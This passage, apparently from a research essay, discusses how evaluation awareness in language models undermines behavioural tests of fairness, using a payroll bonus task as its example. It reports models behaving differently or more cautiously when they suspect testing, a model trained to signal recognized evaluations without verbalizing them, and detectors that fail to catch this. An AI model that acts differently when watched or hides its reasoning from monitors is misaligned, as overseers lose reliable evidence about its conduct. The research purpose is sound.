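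Those written signs can become less frequent even as models recognize evaluations more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

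How often models write that they suspect an evaluation also varies greatly with the model and the task. *Trilemma* (2026) ran seven open-weight models in a simulated workplace where agents acted for different employees. An agent wrote that it suspected an evaluation in 90 of 350 cases, and two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of suspicion less than 5% of the time in every condition. The average was 2.7% when a user's message carried a hint about preferences and 0.9% when a tool's output did. Tasks that supply information through files might therefore arouse less suspicion, or the models might just mention their suspicion less.

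A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for fairness only if it changes the split. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether such suspicion affects behaviour in general as mixed. In some experiments, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. If a model paid everyone equally because it suspected a test and thought equal pay would look fair, the test would overstate its leaning towards equality.

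People behave differently in experiments too, because they guess what the experimenter hopes to see. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison after giving a series of ethical scenarios to agents that played characters. A sceptical character asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Each character saw all the scenarios in one conversation, which made the pattern easier to spot. A researcher who files bonuses with the same assistant thirty times should therefore start a new conversation each time.

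According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol about being evaluated. Apollo Research tested it before release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. A generous split in a realistic task should be treated with the same caution if the model may have known it was being tested.

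Researchers would like to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognizes an evaluation, but to test their methods they need cases where they already know the answer. Donnelly and colleagues created some by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its reply whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

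The training worked much better on exam questions than on agent tasks. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to the MMLU exam questions, but to 0.2% or less on two sets of agent tasks. Even when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated, it added the sign to only 6.3% of tasks in one set and 0.4% in the other. The original model had voiced suspicion in 13.5% of runs on one of these sets, so the missing signs don't show that the agent tasks seemed real. A detector trained on exam questions might therefore be useless for realistic tasks such as payroll.

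The alternative is to make the test harder to recognize. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method that replays past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post about the method, reports that models in these replays showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use. For kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agents with tools are the hardest case because their behaviour depends on files and other systems that a researcher has to recreate. The bonus task, for example, needs a believable folder, a working payroll form and a manager who replies.

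### One disposition or several

On one view, a stable tendency counts as a disposition even if it has exceptions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this view of their shared-fund game, where Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating and o1-mini kept contributing little when the settings changed. They attribute this to fundamental strategic tendencies. Abels and colleagues' success in predicting behaviour in one game from behaviour in another also supports this view. People's behaviour varies with the situation too, and their choices in games predict little of what they do elsewhere, yet we still call some people generous.

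A model can also have a preference that is too weak to survive rewording. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All of them avoided risk and ranked the investments fairly consistently. But the strength of a preference changed when the researchers moved an option within the list or added one that was clearly worse. These changes affected the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. An assistant that switches from equal pay to pay by output when the rows change order may therefore have a real but weak preference for equal pay.

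The opposing view is that behaviour this dependent on context reveals no single disposition. GPT-4.1 paid everyone equally in the roster task but concentrated work on a minority of residents when acting as mayor, so calling it egalitarian would have misled anyone who used it as mayor. In Abels and colleagues' experiment, the same model was altruistic or self-interested depending on whether it was answering an instrument or playing a game. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more in the dictator game after the researchers induced sadness, while models without reasoning responded inconsistently.

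Training can also change a model's tendencies. Buchanan and Foster trained one open-weight model to show preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched those levels closely. A disposition found in one version of a model therefore may not persist after the next update.

The two views are closer than they seem, because a disposition can include a condition. For example, the disposition "pays equally when told to equalize pay, and by merit when told to be fair" would fit both of GPT-4.1's results. But a researcher who adds enough conditions can fit any set of results afterwards, just as Manning and Horton's arbitrary personas fitted single games. So the rule has to predict choices that the researcher hasn't yet seen.

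Manning and Horton's design offers a way to check this. They defined their whole family of games in advance, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them, so their results apply to the whole family. A researcher could likewise define a family of 500 payroll jobs by combining five team sizes, four kinds of work record, five managers and five formats. The model would do 100 of them, drawn at random. The researcher would write down a rule after seeing 50 and use it to predict the other 50. If the rule predicted no better than always guessing the model's most common split, it would not describe a disposition, however well it fitted the first 50.
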